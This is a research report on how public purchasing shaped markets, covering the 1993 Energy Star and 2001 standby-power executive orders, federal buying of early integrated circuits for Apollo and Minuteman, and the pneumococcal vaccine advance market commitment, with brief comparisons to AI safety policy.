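Federal agencies bought about half a million personal computers a year, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, a paper written soon after the order. The paper's estimate that this was 5% to 10% of US computer purchases looks too high. Americans bought 12.1 million computers in 1993 and 14.8 million in 1994, according to the Buildings Energy Data Book's *Total Office Equipment Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012), so the government's share would have been 3% to 4%.

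Even that share was enough to make a cheap feature worth adding. If the low-power mode had added $1 to the cost of a computer, putting it in all 12.1 million computers sold in 1993 would have cost manufacturers about $24 for each computer the government bought. Agencies were spending about $6,000 per computer, including associated equipment, so the profit on a sale was probably well above $24. The same calculation for the 1967 car safety features gives at least $3,400 per government car, more than twice the most the government could legally pay for a car.

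According to Koomey and colleagues, manufacturers put the cost of meeting the Energy Star standard at close to zero. Federal spending was small, but it took little money to change the manufacturers' decision, so the small budget is not a reason to expect that the order would fail.

### How much the order contributed

The Data Book gives Energy Star's share of the whole US market for several kinds of office equipment. EPA extended the label to some of these products later, and the 1993 order did not name them.

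| Product | Named in the 1993 order | First year in the data | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Yes | 41% (1993) | 50% | 73% | 79% |
| Monitors | Yes | 19% (1993) | 50% | 93% | 95% |
| Printers | Yes | 80% (1993) | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Fax machines | No | 14% (1995) | 57% | 74% | 91% |
| Copiers | No | 24% (1995) | 35% | 45% | 65% |
| Scanners | No | 30% (1997) | 30% | 40% | 50% |

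The 1993 figure for computers is doubtful. *Energy star computers* reports that the first compliant products went on sale in June of that year. They would have needed about 70% of sales from then on to reach 41% for the year, but their share for all of 1994 was only 50%. The Data Book may have counted machines that met the standard but did not yet carry the label.

People who worked on these programmes give the order much of the credit. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues write in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that manufacturers paid little attention to Energy Star until Clinton signed the order, when participation jumped "almost overnight". They say manufacturers feared losing federal sales and also expected other customers to follow the government. Koomey and colleagues call the order "a major reason" for the rapid adoption of Energy Star equipment.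 By the end of 1994, all major manufacturers had joined and more than 2,000 models qualified.

But the label had attracted manufacturers before the order. Ten months before Clinton signed it, EPA (1992) announced its first agreements with eight companies, including Apple, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and IBM, which together had 35% of US sales of personal computers and workstations. The first products arrived two months after the order, so their designers had probably started work before it.

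Fax machines are the best evidence that a product could spread without being named in the order. They reached 91% in their fourth year, compared with 79% for computers. But copiers and scanners were slower, and fax manufacturers were joining a label that the computer order had already made important. They may also have felt some pressure from federal buyers, because a 1994 order told agencies to buy more products from the most efficient quarter of the market (Payne, Cheung and Fisher 2014, *Evolution of Energy Efficiency Programs Over Time*).

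The order probably brought in the remaining computer manufacturers sooner than the label alone would have. Because the change cost little, they made it to nearly all their machines instead of building a special version for the government. The label also meant that agencies didn't have to write a technical specification, and that private customers could ask for the same thing. Those customers had some reason to ask, since EPA (1994) estimated that an office where a third of the computers stayed on all the time could save $2,400 a year by buying 100 efficient machines with monitors.

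The order may also have made the Energy Star label stricter. It required manufacturers to ship machines with the low-power feature turned on, which Energy Star did not require for computers and monitors until October 1995. EPA might have made the change anyway. The setting mattered because the feature saves no energy if a computer's owner never turns it on. *Product Purchasing and Computer Power Management for Federal Agencies* explains that a 2007 order still had to tell agencies to activate it.

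Energy Star's share of computer sales later fell sharply twice, possibly because the standard became harder to meet. It fell from 92% in 1998 to 47% in 1999, recovered to 86% in 2000, then fell again from 81% in 2006 to 21% in 2008. The Data Book doesn't explain these drops, but EPA tightened the standard several times, eventually cutting the limit for the low-power mode to 2 watts or less. Even at the 2008 share, manufacturers sold about 20 million compliant computers, almost certainly far more than federal agencies needed, so they could supply the government without changing the rest of their products.

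### The one-watt limit

Many devices use power even when they are off, for example while waiting for a signal from a remote control. In 1997 Alan Meier of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory proposed limiting this standby power to one watt, but not until 2010, so that manufacturers could adapt during their normal redesigns. President Bush took up the issue after seeing an exhibit built by the laboratory, and in July 2001 he signed Executive Order 13221.

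The order told agencies to buy off-the-shelf products that used "no more than one watt" on standby or, if none existed, those that used the least standby power. Agencies had to comply only where doing so was practicable, saved money over the product's life and did not make the product perform worse.

The Federal Energy Management Program, an office in the Department of Energy, had to make this requirement usable. It first proposed to define standby as the state of a device that was off or not doing its main job. After talks with industry, it chose a simpler definition of standby as the lowest power a device uses while plugged in. This allowed the office to use one test for every product, but it also meant that a device with a switch that cut the power completely scored zero even if its owner never used the switch.

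Buyers had no public source of standby power figures for most products. The office asked manufacturers to submit their own measurements voluntarily and published them online, hoping that companies would compete for the top of the list. The database grew from 80 products from six manufacturers in January 2002 to nearly 1,500 from 27 a year later. Many of the additions may have been products that manufacturers already sold, so the growth does not show that they had redesigned all of them.

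The office then set a limit for each type of product. It checked whether the models at one watt or less were varied enough for agencies' needs and came from at least three suppliers. If not, it tried two watts, and so on. The first limits were one watt for laptops and printers, two for monitors, three for desktop computers and four for fax machines. This method gave agencies a reasonable choice of products, but it meant that most limits required no more than several manufacturers had already achieved. In a few cases the office set a limit before it had data showing that enough suitable products existed, and gave manufacturers six to twelve months to prepare.

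Dell went further than the limit required, saying it would design its mainstream desktop computers to use less than one watt. It linked the decision to the order and said that customers worldwide would benefit. This is the clearest example of a manufacturer changing its ordinary products in response to either order. The change was cheap, since Harris and colleagues estimated that reducing standby power typically cost no more than $1 per device and saved about $10 of electricity over six years.

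Dell had other reasons to act. The Japanese government had agreed with industry to cut standby power to one watt for many products by 2003, and members of both houses of Congress had introduced bills for mandatory limits. The key research was also largely finished before the order. Power Integrations had patented a power supply that used less than one watt on standby, based on a design from 1997, four years earlier. The Japanese government, by contrast, had paid directly for research on low-standby technology.

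Harris and colleagues estimated that after five years the order would save federal agencies about 230 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and the whole country nearly 4,000. They assumed that the order's effect on the wider market would grow from 10% to 50%, so the national figure is not evidence of spillover. Nobody can now check that assumption properly, because the office stopped collecting its own data and came to rely on Energy Star's, which cover only products that qualify for the label. Payne and colleagues point out that the office therefore cannot tell how much the standby rule has affected other products.

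### Agencies that ignored the rules

Harris and colleagues also assumed that agencies' compliance with the standby rule would rise from 20% to 80% within five years. A study of a similar requirement suggests that this was far too optimistic. In 2005 Congress required agencies to buy Energy Star products, or others that the Department of Energy had designated as efficient, in every product category that had them. Capanna, Devranoglu and Loper (2008) tested compliance for the Alliance to Save Energy, an advocacy group, in *A Review of Federal Agency Compliance with Energy-Efficient Procurement Laws*.

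Researchers examined 164 requests for bids that included products covered by the law. Only 12, or 7%, properly asked for efficient products. The researchers also spoke to 25 procurement officials. Only two knew the requirement in detail and accepted responsibility for including it. Seven were vaguely familiar with it, and the other 16 had not heard of it or did not know which products it covered.

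Part of the problem was that each person expected someone else to apply the rule. Procurement officials generally bought what their colleagues requested, and some said they could not judge whether a product was efficient because they were not engineers. The engineers who wrote the specifications trusted the procurement officials to add any legal requirements. Many purchases were also urgent, and the Department of Energy had stopped its training programme in 2006 to save money.

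Official sales websites also made compliance harder. GSA's site had no product identified as compliant in 41 of the 63 categories covered by the law. The Defense Logistics Agency's site had none in 59 of 74 categories. More than 300,000 federal employees had cards they could use to buy from these sites, and employees made 26.5 million card purchases in fiscal year 2004. Both agencies resisted removing inefficient products, arguing that their job was to supply what customers wanted.

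The study probably overstates how many inefficient products agencies bought, because Capanna and colleagues could not see what suppliers delivered and some efficient products on the websites lacked the correct label. A buyer who had never heard of the rule could also get a compliant product by chance, especially when buying a computer, since 81% of computers sold in 2006 met the Energy Star standard. The buyer's ignorance would have mattered much more for products whose market had not already shifted towards efficient models.

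Manufacturers may have responded to the 1993 order because they expected agencies to follow it. If they had expected only 7% of federal purchases to depend on the low-power feature, the $1 change would have cost them about $346 for each sale that depended on it, instead of $24. The 7% comes from a different rule and a later period, so this only illustrates how poor compliance can reduce a buyer's influence even if its budget stays the same. The suppliers that Capanna and colleagues interviewed all knew about the 2005 law but still listed inefficient products on the government's websites. They said they would supply efficient products whenever agencies asked for them.

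A rule that depends on thousands of separate purchases is more likely to work if someone applies it before the buyer chooses. In 2007 Congress set a deadline for removing non-compliant products from the two websites. By 2014 GSA's site marked products that met the standby limit and warned buyers who chose others in the categories it covered, but buyers could still complete the purchase. The Department of Energy's office had no budget and little authority to audit them. EPA's *Evaluation of the Environmentally Preferable Purchasing Program* (2013) surveyed more than 2,500 federal purchasers and found that environmentally preferable purchasing was much more common than in 2001 but "still not routine".

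## Military and space purchases of early computer chips

For a few years the US government bought almost every integrated circuit that American firms sold, though it was a minor customer for cars and computers. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and their connections on one small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. In 1962 federal agencies bought all the integrated circuits sold, for a total of $4 million. In 1964 they still bought 85%, mainly for the computers that guided the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II nuclear missile. By 1978 their share was 10%, so chips are a good case for studying how a public buyer's influence changes as the private market grows.

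### Why the missile and the spacecraft needed chips

By 1960 a single transistor was quite reliable, but a guidance computer had so many parts that it still failed too often. Many of the faults were in the connections between parts. Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), a paper on the government's role in microelectronics, explains that chips promised to solve both problems. They also saved weight and space. The finished Apollo computer weighed 58 pounds and filled one cubic foot, according to *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (1965) by Eldon Hall, who led the hardware design at the MIT laboratory that developed the computer for NASA.

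Minuteman missiles stood in underground silos and had to be ready to launch at the first sign of an attack. Their gyroscopes took hours to warm up, so much of the electronics had to stay on, possibly for years. Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* describes how Autonetics, which built the guidance system, prepared for this in 1960. Autonetics planned to station specialists in every component maker's plant, and it gave each part a serial number and a manufacturing record. The later Minuteman II replaced many of the separate transistors with chips.

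Fairchild Semiconductor supplied the first Apollo chips, and Philco later made them too. The Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* puts Apollo's needs at 200,000 Fairchild chips and reports that Texas Instruments and Westinghouse built custom chips for the Minuteman II missile. According to another page from the museum, Texas Instruments won its contract for 13 Minuteman designs in the autumn of 1962, and by 1965 the missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest user of chips.

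Private buyers were more cautious. Slomovic reports that IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against chips for its new System/360 computers. NASA and the Air Force accepted the risk of a new technology because chips solved a problem they could not easily solve otherwise.

### The government's share of sales

The economist John Tilton compiled the standard figures in 1971, and Slomovic reprints them. Tilton estimated the government's purchases for the first three years. Subtracting government purchases from total sales gives the purchases of all other customers.

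| Year | Government purchases ($ million) | Other customers' purchases ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 312 | 37% |

The exact rate of decline is uncertain. Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) gives another series, in which the share was 55% in 1965 and 36% in 1969.

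Federal agencies spent only about $54 million on chips from 1962 to 1964, but they dominated the market because hardly anyone else was buying.

Military and space buyers also had no equivalent of the $1,500 limit on cars. In the mid-to-late 1950s, the military paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices, according to Slomovic. Langlois and Steinmueller's *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (1999) cites a study that found a fourfold difference for transistors. The historian Leslie Berlin, quoted in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), says the Defense Department would pay "almost anything" for a light, reliable circuit.

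### Who paid for the invention

The armed services had been paying for research on smaller electronics since the early 1950s, but their programmes pursued other designs and did not produce the integrated circuit. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on small standard modules, mainly at RCA. The Navy worked on circuits made from thin films. The Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", which aimed to make solid devices that did a circuit's job without the usual separate parts.

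Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had no government funding when he built the first integrated circuit. In August 1958 he demonstrated a working circuit made entirely of semiconductor parts, and two weeks later he showed one on a single bar of germanium. At Fairchild, Jean Hoerni had developed the planar process, a way of making transistors in large batches, also without government funding. The planar process made obsolete most of the transistor production lines that the military had helped to fund. Hoerni's colleague Robert Noyce extended the process to whole circuits and applied for a patent in July 1959.

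Texas Instruments and Fairchild both hoped for military orders. Slomovic writes that Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in mind when Kilby made his circuit, though Mowery notes that the company saw the commercial potential from the beginning. Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize. It was pull funding, but informal, because the government had not specified this device or promised to buy it. Apollo could not have prompted the original research, because Fairchild was already finishing its first family of chips when President Kennedy announced the Moon goal in May 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*.

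Government money helped turn the integrated circuit from an invention into a product. After Kilby's demonstration, the Air Force gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to design and make silicon circuits for particular functions. The 1962 Minuteman contract covered development as well as production. Platzek and Kilby's *Minuteman integrated circuits* (1964) argues that custom chips required missile and chip engineers to work closely together.

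The armed services' research money went mostly to established companies. In 1959 the government funded $16.2 million of semiconductor research and the firms funded $54 million, according to figures that Langlois and Steinmueller take from Tilton. Nine older firms, most of them makers of vacuum tubes, received 78% of the government's research money but made only 37% of semiconductor sales. Newer firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received 22% of the research money but made 69% of sales to the military.

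Much of the difference probably arises because an official who funds research has to guess which approach will work, while a buyer only has to recognise a product that does. But the failed programmes may still have had some value, since private firms learned from them how much the military wanted smaller electronics.

### How large orders lowered the price

A new chip is expensive partly because most copies don't work. Slomovic reports that in the 1970s, typically 8.9% of chips survived every stage of manufacturing and testing for a new product, and 25.9% for a mature one. On a silicon wafer that holds 300 chips, that is an increase from about 27 good chips to 78, so if the wafer still costs the same to process, each good chip costs about a third as much. Manufacturers raise this proportion largely by making more chips and finding out what goes wrong, so a customer who places a large early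 order also pays for learning that benefits later customers.

Tilton found that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time the total number of devices ever made doubled. Silicon transistors, which the military also bought early, give a worked example. Using the sales data in Langlois and Steinmueller:

1. American firms sold 56.3 million silicon transistors from 1957 to 1962.
2. They sold another 50.6 million in 1963, which multiplied the running total by 1.9, or a little less than one doubling.
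3. Tilton's rule would therefore cut the 1962 average price of $4.39 to between $3.16 and $3.57.
4. The actual average price in 1963 was $2.65.

Langlois and Steinmueller attribute the unusually sharp fall in silicon prices to the planar process. The average price may also have fallen because more of the buyers were private customers, who paid less. Learning from volume was therefore only part of the reason prices fell.

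A November 1965 trade article, reprinted in RF Cafe's *Integrated Circuit Industry*, put the average price of a chip at $20 in 1963 and projected that it would fall to $1 by 1970. Fairchild was already selling one simple chip for 99 cents. By the end of 1964, the government had bought $54 million of the $61 million worth of chips sold since 1962, so it had paid for most of what manufacturers learned early on about making them.

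Mowery argues that military orders reduced chip costs enough to create strong commercial demand. In the supplier's formula, these purchases increased V, the extra profit from private customers. The budget argument fails when purchases have this effect. Government purchases were enough for chips, whereas with cars, the government needed carmakers to believe it would regulate them.

### Testing chips for hidden defects

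The work on reliability is the closest parallel to AI safety research, because engineers had to find out how a new technology failed before they could trust it. Hall's team built nearly all of the Apollo computer's logic from one simple chip, a three-input NOR gate, whose output is on only when all three inputs are off. Engineers can perform any logical operation by connecting enough of these gates. Using a single design required a few extra chips, but it allowed several firms to make interchangeable versions and gave the team many identical parts to study.

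Apollo needed failure rates so low that testing a small sample from each delivery could not confirm them. Testing every chip was not enough either, because some defects appeared only after long use. The laboratory therefore put deliveries through a sequence that included inspection, repeated heating and cooling, a centrifuge and 168 hours of operation, then investigated every failure. Engineers could reject a whole delivery if too many chips failed or if the failures were of a kind that testing could not reliably catch.

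Failure rates differed widely between manufacturers. In the first qualification tests, 5% of one firm's chips failed, compared with 26% and 58% for two others. The best firm's chips then had no failures in computer use up to October 1964, while the worst firm's failed 26 times. By June 1966, chips in the Apollo computers were failing about once every 33 million hours of operation, a figure based on 221 million hours of data in a later report by Hall (1966).

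The laboratory told manufacturers what it had found so that they could correct their processes. Such feedback had to continue after a supplier qualified. For example, nobody bought one qualified firm's NOR gate between June and October 1964, so the firm stopped making it. When production resumed, several batches had more dead chips than usual until reports from customers helped the firm reduce the number.

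Civilian customers benefited if a manufacturer corrected a process that it also used for their chips. The manufacturer paid for such a correction only once. Testing each chip for 168 hours was a recurring cost, so firms had less reason to do it for customers who could tolerate an occasional failure.

Military purchasing rules also spread knowledge between manufacturers. To avoid depending on one company, the armed services required a second source, meaning another American firm that could make an identical part. Mowery explains that suppliers had to share their designs and enough of their production methods for the second firm's parts to match.

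The evidence that the testing methods themselves spread is less direct. Slomovic reports that firms used their experience of military production to make commercial chips, and occasionally sold military designs to civilians. *Automated Testing of Integrated Circuits* (1977), an instructional course, taught that a chip's reliability depended on screening and testing as well as on its design and manufacture. This is consistent with the methods having spread from Apollo and Minuteman, but computer makers also needed reliable chips and might have developed similar tests anyway.

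Military and civilian customers both wanted reliable chips, so a firm that made its chips more reliable could sell them to either group. AI safety features that mainly protect third parties lack this advantage.

### Losing influence as the market grew

Cheaper chips attracted so many private customers that the government became a minor one. Its share of all semiconductor sales, including individual transistors, fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977. Its yearly spending on semiconductors rose from $258 million to $536 million over the same period, before adjusting for inflation, but it lost influence because the rest of the market grew much faster. Federal AI contracts today make up a few per cent of leading AI developers' revenue, well below the government's 12% share of semiconductor sales in 1977.

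The military also became a less attractive customer. It wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, had its own strict programme for proving reliability, and expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon was in service. By the 1970s the chips in its weapons were often less advanced than those in civilian products.

The Defense Department tried to catch up through the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme, which began around 1980. The department planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years. Mowery reports that the programme lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives.

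All six contractors in the first main phase, including IBM and Texas Instruments, delivered working systems, though most were late. But by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving equipment with the new chips. The contractors blamed managers of weapons programmes, who did not want to risk an untried part that cost more than older ones. In the 1960s companies had invested in research because they expected orders, but this time the government paid for the research and placed few orders.

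The Defense Department also restricted commercial use of the results because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy them. This threatened to keep the contractors out of the much larger civilian market, although they had put about $300 million of their own money into the work. Intel refused to take part and was preparing to release a commercial chip with more than a million transistors. General Electric paid for its own similar programme, which was about a year behind the government's. The industry was already moving in this direction, so the programme probably changed the timing of the research more than its subject.

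Military research could still influence the industry when it solved a problem many chip designers had. MOSIS, for example, grew out of a 1970s programme at DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. MOSIS let several projects share one wafer and split the cost of manufacturing. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) credits it with revolutionising chip fabrication.

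### How much the purchases mattered

Historians of the industry generally think that government orders did more for early semiconductors than government research funding did. A 1977 MIT study quoted by Slomovic found that "substantially none" of the major innovations came directly from military-sponsored research. Historians agree less about how much of the American industry's success to credit to the orders.

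The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, states in *Rewire* (2022) that military procurement drove the commercialisation of new chip technology. The economist Richard Levin, whose research Slomovic relies on heavily, was more restrained, calling the contribution of public policy considerable but modest compared with its role in farming and aviation.

Langlois and Steinmueller take a middle position. They think that without military revenue, American firms would probably have progressed at about the same pace as European and Japanese ones. But they question the common claim that military spending explains why the United States overtook Europe, since European firms remained competitive in germanium transistors until at least 1964. They also stress civilian demand. By 1963, American computer makers were spending about as much on transistors as the whole consumer electronics industry.

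Mowery gives some of the credit to antitrust policy. In 1956 AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to license its semiconductor patents cheaply to anyone. New firms could then enter the industry without inventing everything themselves. The United States therefore had cheap patent licenses, a large computer industry and generous military customers at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects by comparing the country with Europe.

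There is stronger evidence that military demand changed the direction of research. Germanium was cheaper and easier to work with, so European and Japanese firms used it for consumer products such as radios. The American military needed silicon transistors because they worked over a wider range of temperatures. In 1957 a silicon transistor cost almost ten times as much as a germanium one, and its most important uses were military. American firms therefore moved to silicon early, and it turned out to be the material that suited the planar process, on which Noyce based his chip.

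## The advance commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines

Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed their first chips hoping for military orders that nobody had promised. An advance market commitment puts such a promise in a contract. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards supplying poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers would get the money only if they supplied a suitable vaccine and kept its price low for years afterwards.

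Poor countries then adopted the vaccine much faster than similar ones. But two companies received 94% of the money paid out by 2020, and both had nearly finished developing their vaccines before the donors chose the disease. The commitment is therefore better evidence about paying for factories than for research.

### How the commitment worked

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 to encourage research on diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect people who cannot pay much for a vaccine. Vaccine companies also face what economists call a hold-up problem. A company has to pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price, and once it has spent the money, a large buyer can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this may build too small a factory or never start. Kremer,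 Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model the commitment as a solution to this problem, because the donor promises the subsidy before the company invests.

Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, ran the pneumococcal commitment. Gavi's *How it works* sets out the main steps:

1. Italy pledged $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. The World Bank held the donors' payments on its own balance sheet.
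2. Gavi published a target product profile, the minimum standard for an eligible vaccine. It covered matters such as packaging and the strains that the vaccine had to protect against. An independent committee judged whether each vaccine met it.
3. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, invited offers from manufacturers. A successful manufacturer signed a contract to supply a certain number of doses a year for ten years.
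4. The manufacturer became entitled to a share of the $1.5 billion. The share depended on how much of the target of 200 million doses a year it had promised to supply. It received the money as a top-up of $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses.
5. Apart from the top-up, the manufacturer could charge no more than $3.50 per dose. This cap lasted for the whole contract, including the years after the top-up ran out. Gavi paid most of the price and the receiving country contributed the rest.

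A manufacturer that promised 50 million doses a year, for example, was entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. It would receive $7 per dose for the first 107 million doses and $3.50 for the other 393 million. The donors' fund would supply only 18% of its ten-year revenue of $2.1 billion, and the rest would have to come from Gavi's ordinary budget and the receiving countries.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain why a manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised to supply. If the donors had paid $3.50 on every dose until the fund was empty, a single company with a small factory making 30 million doses a year could have collected the whole $1.5 billion in about 14 years. A bigger factory would only have brought the money in sooner. Under Gavi's rule, the same company would get 15% of the fund and would have to promise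 more doses to get more.

The contracts still left manufacturers with considerable risk. Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the final evaluation by the consulting firm Dalberg, reports that the commitment to buy was legally binding for only a small proportion of the contracted doses. If a country was not ready to introduce the vaccine, UNICEF moved its doses to a later year. Gavi and UNICEF regularly forecast too much demand, so manufacturers paid to store unsold vaccine and stopped trusting the forecasts.

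### When a company would take part

A company considering whether to finish a vaccine for this market would go ahead if

**pπ > R**

Here p is the chance that the vaccine succeeds, and π is the profit from supplying it under the commitment, after the costs of production and the factory. R is the remaining development cost, which excludes past research spending because the company cannot get it back.

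Suppose a company supplies 50 million doses a year for ten years. Each dose costs $2.50 to make, and the factory costs $400 million. (These costs are invented.) Selling the doses at $3.50 each would earn a profit of $100 million, and the $375 million top-up would raise it to $475 million.

| | Nearly finished vaccine | Distant vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 90% | 10% |
| Remaining development cost, R | $100 million | $200 million |
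| Expected profit without the top-up | $90 million | $10 million |
| Expected profit with the top-up | $427.5 million | $47.5 million |
| Smallest top-up that would persuade the company | $11 million | $1.9 billion |

The top-up is more than thirty times larger than needed to persuade the company to finish the first vaccine, but too small to make the distant one worth developing. Even if one company supplied the entire market and received the whole $1.5 billion, its expected profit would be $190 million, slightly less than the research would cost. If the profit arrived ten years after the research and the company wanted a return of 10% a year, the necessary top-up would rise from $1.9 billion to about $5.1 billion.

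If donors promised to pay $1.9 billion if research succeeded, and it had a 10% chance of success, they would pay $190 million on average, but no company should believe the promise unless the donors could pay the full amount. A public buyer's total budget therefore limits how much it can credibly promise, even for research that will probably never cost it anything.

### How quickly vaccination spread

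In December 2010, Nicaragua became the first country to introduce a vaccine under the commitment. Supply to the 73 eligible countries grew from 3 million doses that year to about 150 million a year from 2016, according to Gavi's 2021 evaluation. By the end of 2020, UNICEF had bought 1.16 billion doses, and Gavi had approved 63 of the countries for support. Pfizer had received $698 million in top-ups, GSK $540 million and the Serum Institute of India $75 million.

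The number of doses is a poor guide to the number of children protected. The 1.16 billion doses would be enough for 387 million children to have three each, but Kremer and colleagues put the number immunised at more than 150 million, and Gavi counted 215 million children reached by the end of 2019. Stocks, waste and incomplete courses probably account for part of the difference. By 2018 nearly half of the target children in the eligible countries had received all three doses, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. India lowered the average because it had by far the most children but did not introduce the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states.

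The new vaccines reached poor countries unusually quickly. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an earlier evaluation, found that they arrived there one year after they reached rich countries. Wyeth's older pneumococcal vaccine had taken nine years, and the vaccine against Hib, another bacterium that causes meningitis, had taken eight. In the first six years, 53 eligible countries introduced the new pneumococcal vaccines. At the same stage, only 19 had introduced the Hib vaccine, and only 19 had introduced the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea.

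Kremer and colleagues used rotavirus to estimate how many children benefited from the faster introduction. They compared the two vaccines as follows:

1. For each year after a vaccine first appeared, they divided its coverage in the eligible countries by its coverage worldwide. The pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the worldwide rate almost five years sooner than the rotavirus vaccine.
2. They multiplied each year's gap between the two ratios by the worldwide coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine, then by the number of infants in the eligible countries.
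3. Adding up the years gave 67 million children who would have missed the vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the one for rotavirus.
4. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, the faster introduction saved more than 12 million years of healthy life.

The calculation attributes the whole difference between the vaccines to the commitment, which is generous. Gavi had decided to offer the pneumococcal vaccine in 2006, and WHO recommended it in 2007 for countries where many young children died. Earlier campaigns had also made governments more aware of the disease. In Dalberg's interviews, few national officials knew much about the commitment, and they did not mention its guarantees of price and supply as a main reason for adopting the vaccine. The commitment could still have helped them indirectly by increasing the number of doses available. *Unjournal Evals*,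 which summarises an outside review of Kremer and colleagues' paper, calls checks on the robustness of the paper's estimates an obvious next step.

Estimates of deaths averted come from models of the disease. Boston Consulting Group estimated that vaccinating 49 million children had prevented 230,000 to 290,000 deaths by 2015. Kremer and colleagues estimate 700,000 for the first decade. Both estimates imply about five deaths averted per 1,000 children immunised, though they may agree only because they rely on similar models. At that rate, vaccinating the 67 million extra children in the rotavirus comparison would have averted a little over 300,000 deaths. The rest of the 700,000 come from the vaccine itself, which countries would have introduced more slowly without the commitment.

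Kremer and colleagues cite a cost of $83 for each year of healthy life saved by the vaccine, but write that this does not prove the commitment was good value, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. They argue that the vaccine was such a bargain that even a small chance of getting it to children sooner was worth paying for.

### Factories more than research

The commitment's first official aim was to speed up the development of suitable vaccines, but it mostly failed. When the donors chose pneumococcus in 2006, GSK and Wyeth (Pfizer's predecessor) already had late-stage vaccines that would meet the specification. Both vaccines reached the market around the dates the companies had expected before the commitment existed. Boston Consulting Group concluded that the commitment had "very little influence" on the speed of research, and that its designers had understood from the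 start that it would not affect these two vaccines.

Some had hoped the commitment would bring in a third manufacturer. The Serum Institute produced a vaccine in 2020, five years later than expected, after eight or nine years of clinical trials. The institute also had a grant from the Gates Foundation, so the commitment was not its only reason to continue. All five vaccine manufacturers that Dalberg interviewed said the commitment had not noticeably accelerated their research on new pneumococcal vaccines.

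GSK and Pfizer developed their pneumococcal vaccines for rich countries, where they could charge far more, and would have done so even if poor countries had never bought any. The countries eligible for the advance commitment accounted for only about 10% of worldwide sales by value. This fits the argument that buyers have little influence over development when their budgets are small relative to the market.

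But this small market did influence one kind of development. GSK and Pfizer each developed a four-dose vial, which takes up less refrigerated space and costs less per dose. They had to change the formulation, run clinical studies and get WHO's approval again. One company told Dalberg that it would probably not have made this investment without the commitment. The vial cost much less to develop than a new vaccine. It was mainly useful in poor countries, so sales in a larger market would not have paid for it anyway.

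The commitment also helped to pay for factories. GSK said it had invested $400 million in production, and Pfizer more than $100 million. These figures overstate the effect, because both companies had planned some of the expansion before the commitment began, and GSK's new plant in Singapore also made vaccines for other markets. Even so, Boston Consulting Group found that each company had decided to expand further because of the commitment.

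Kremer and colleagues defend the emphasis on factories. In their theory, the main obstacle early in a vaccine's development is that a company may not do the research, but as the vaccine nears completion, the main obstacle is that the company may build too little capacity to supply poor countries. On this view, capacity was the right thing for the pneumococcal commitment to buy. They also argue that a commitment for a vaccine further from completion might have greater benefits, so the pilot's success does not show that it was the best use of $1.5 billion.

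UNICEF deliberately bought less vaccine in its first three rounds than it expected countries to need, to keep some of the fund for a third manufacturer. GSK and Pfizer therefore expanded production less than they might have. This contributed to shortages in 2012 and 2013 that delayed the vaccine's introduction in several countries, and GSK's production problems in 2013 cut supply by another 14 million doses.

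### The dispute over price

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, accepted that the commitment had achieved something but thought it paid too much. MSF Access Campaign (2020) argued that the designers had set the $3.50 cap without enough information about production costs, and that a lower cap might still have attracted manufacturers. Over the following decade, Pfizer and GSK reduced their prices by only about 15%. MSF also worried about countries that become too rich for Gavi's support and then have to pay the full price.

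The top-up was even easier to criticize, because it went mostly to companies that already had a very profitable product. In *MSF responds to news that Gavi will release funds*, the MSF Access Campaign put Pfizer's and GSK's combined worldwide sales of the vaccines at $56 billion and said Gavi should have reserved the subsidy for a truly new product.

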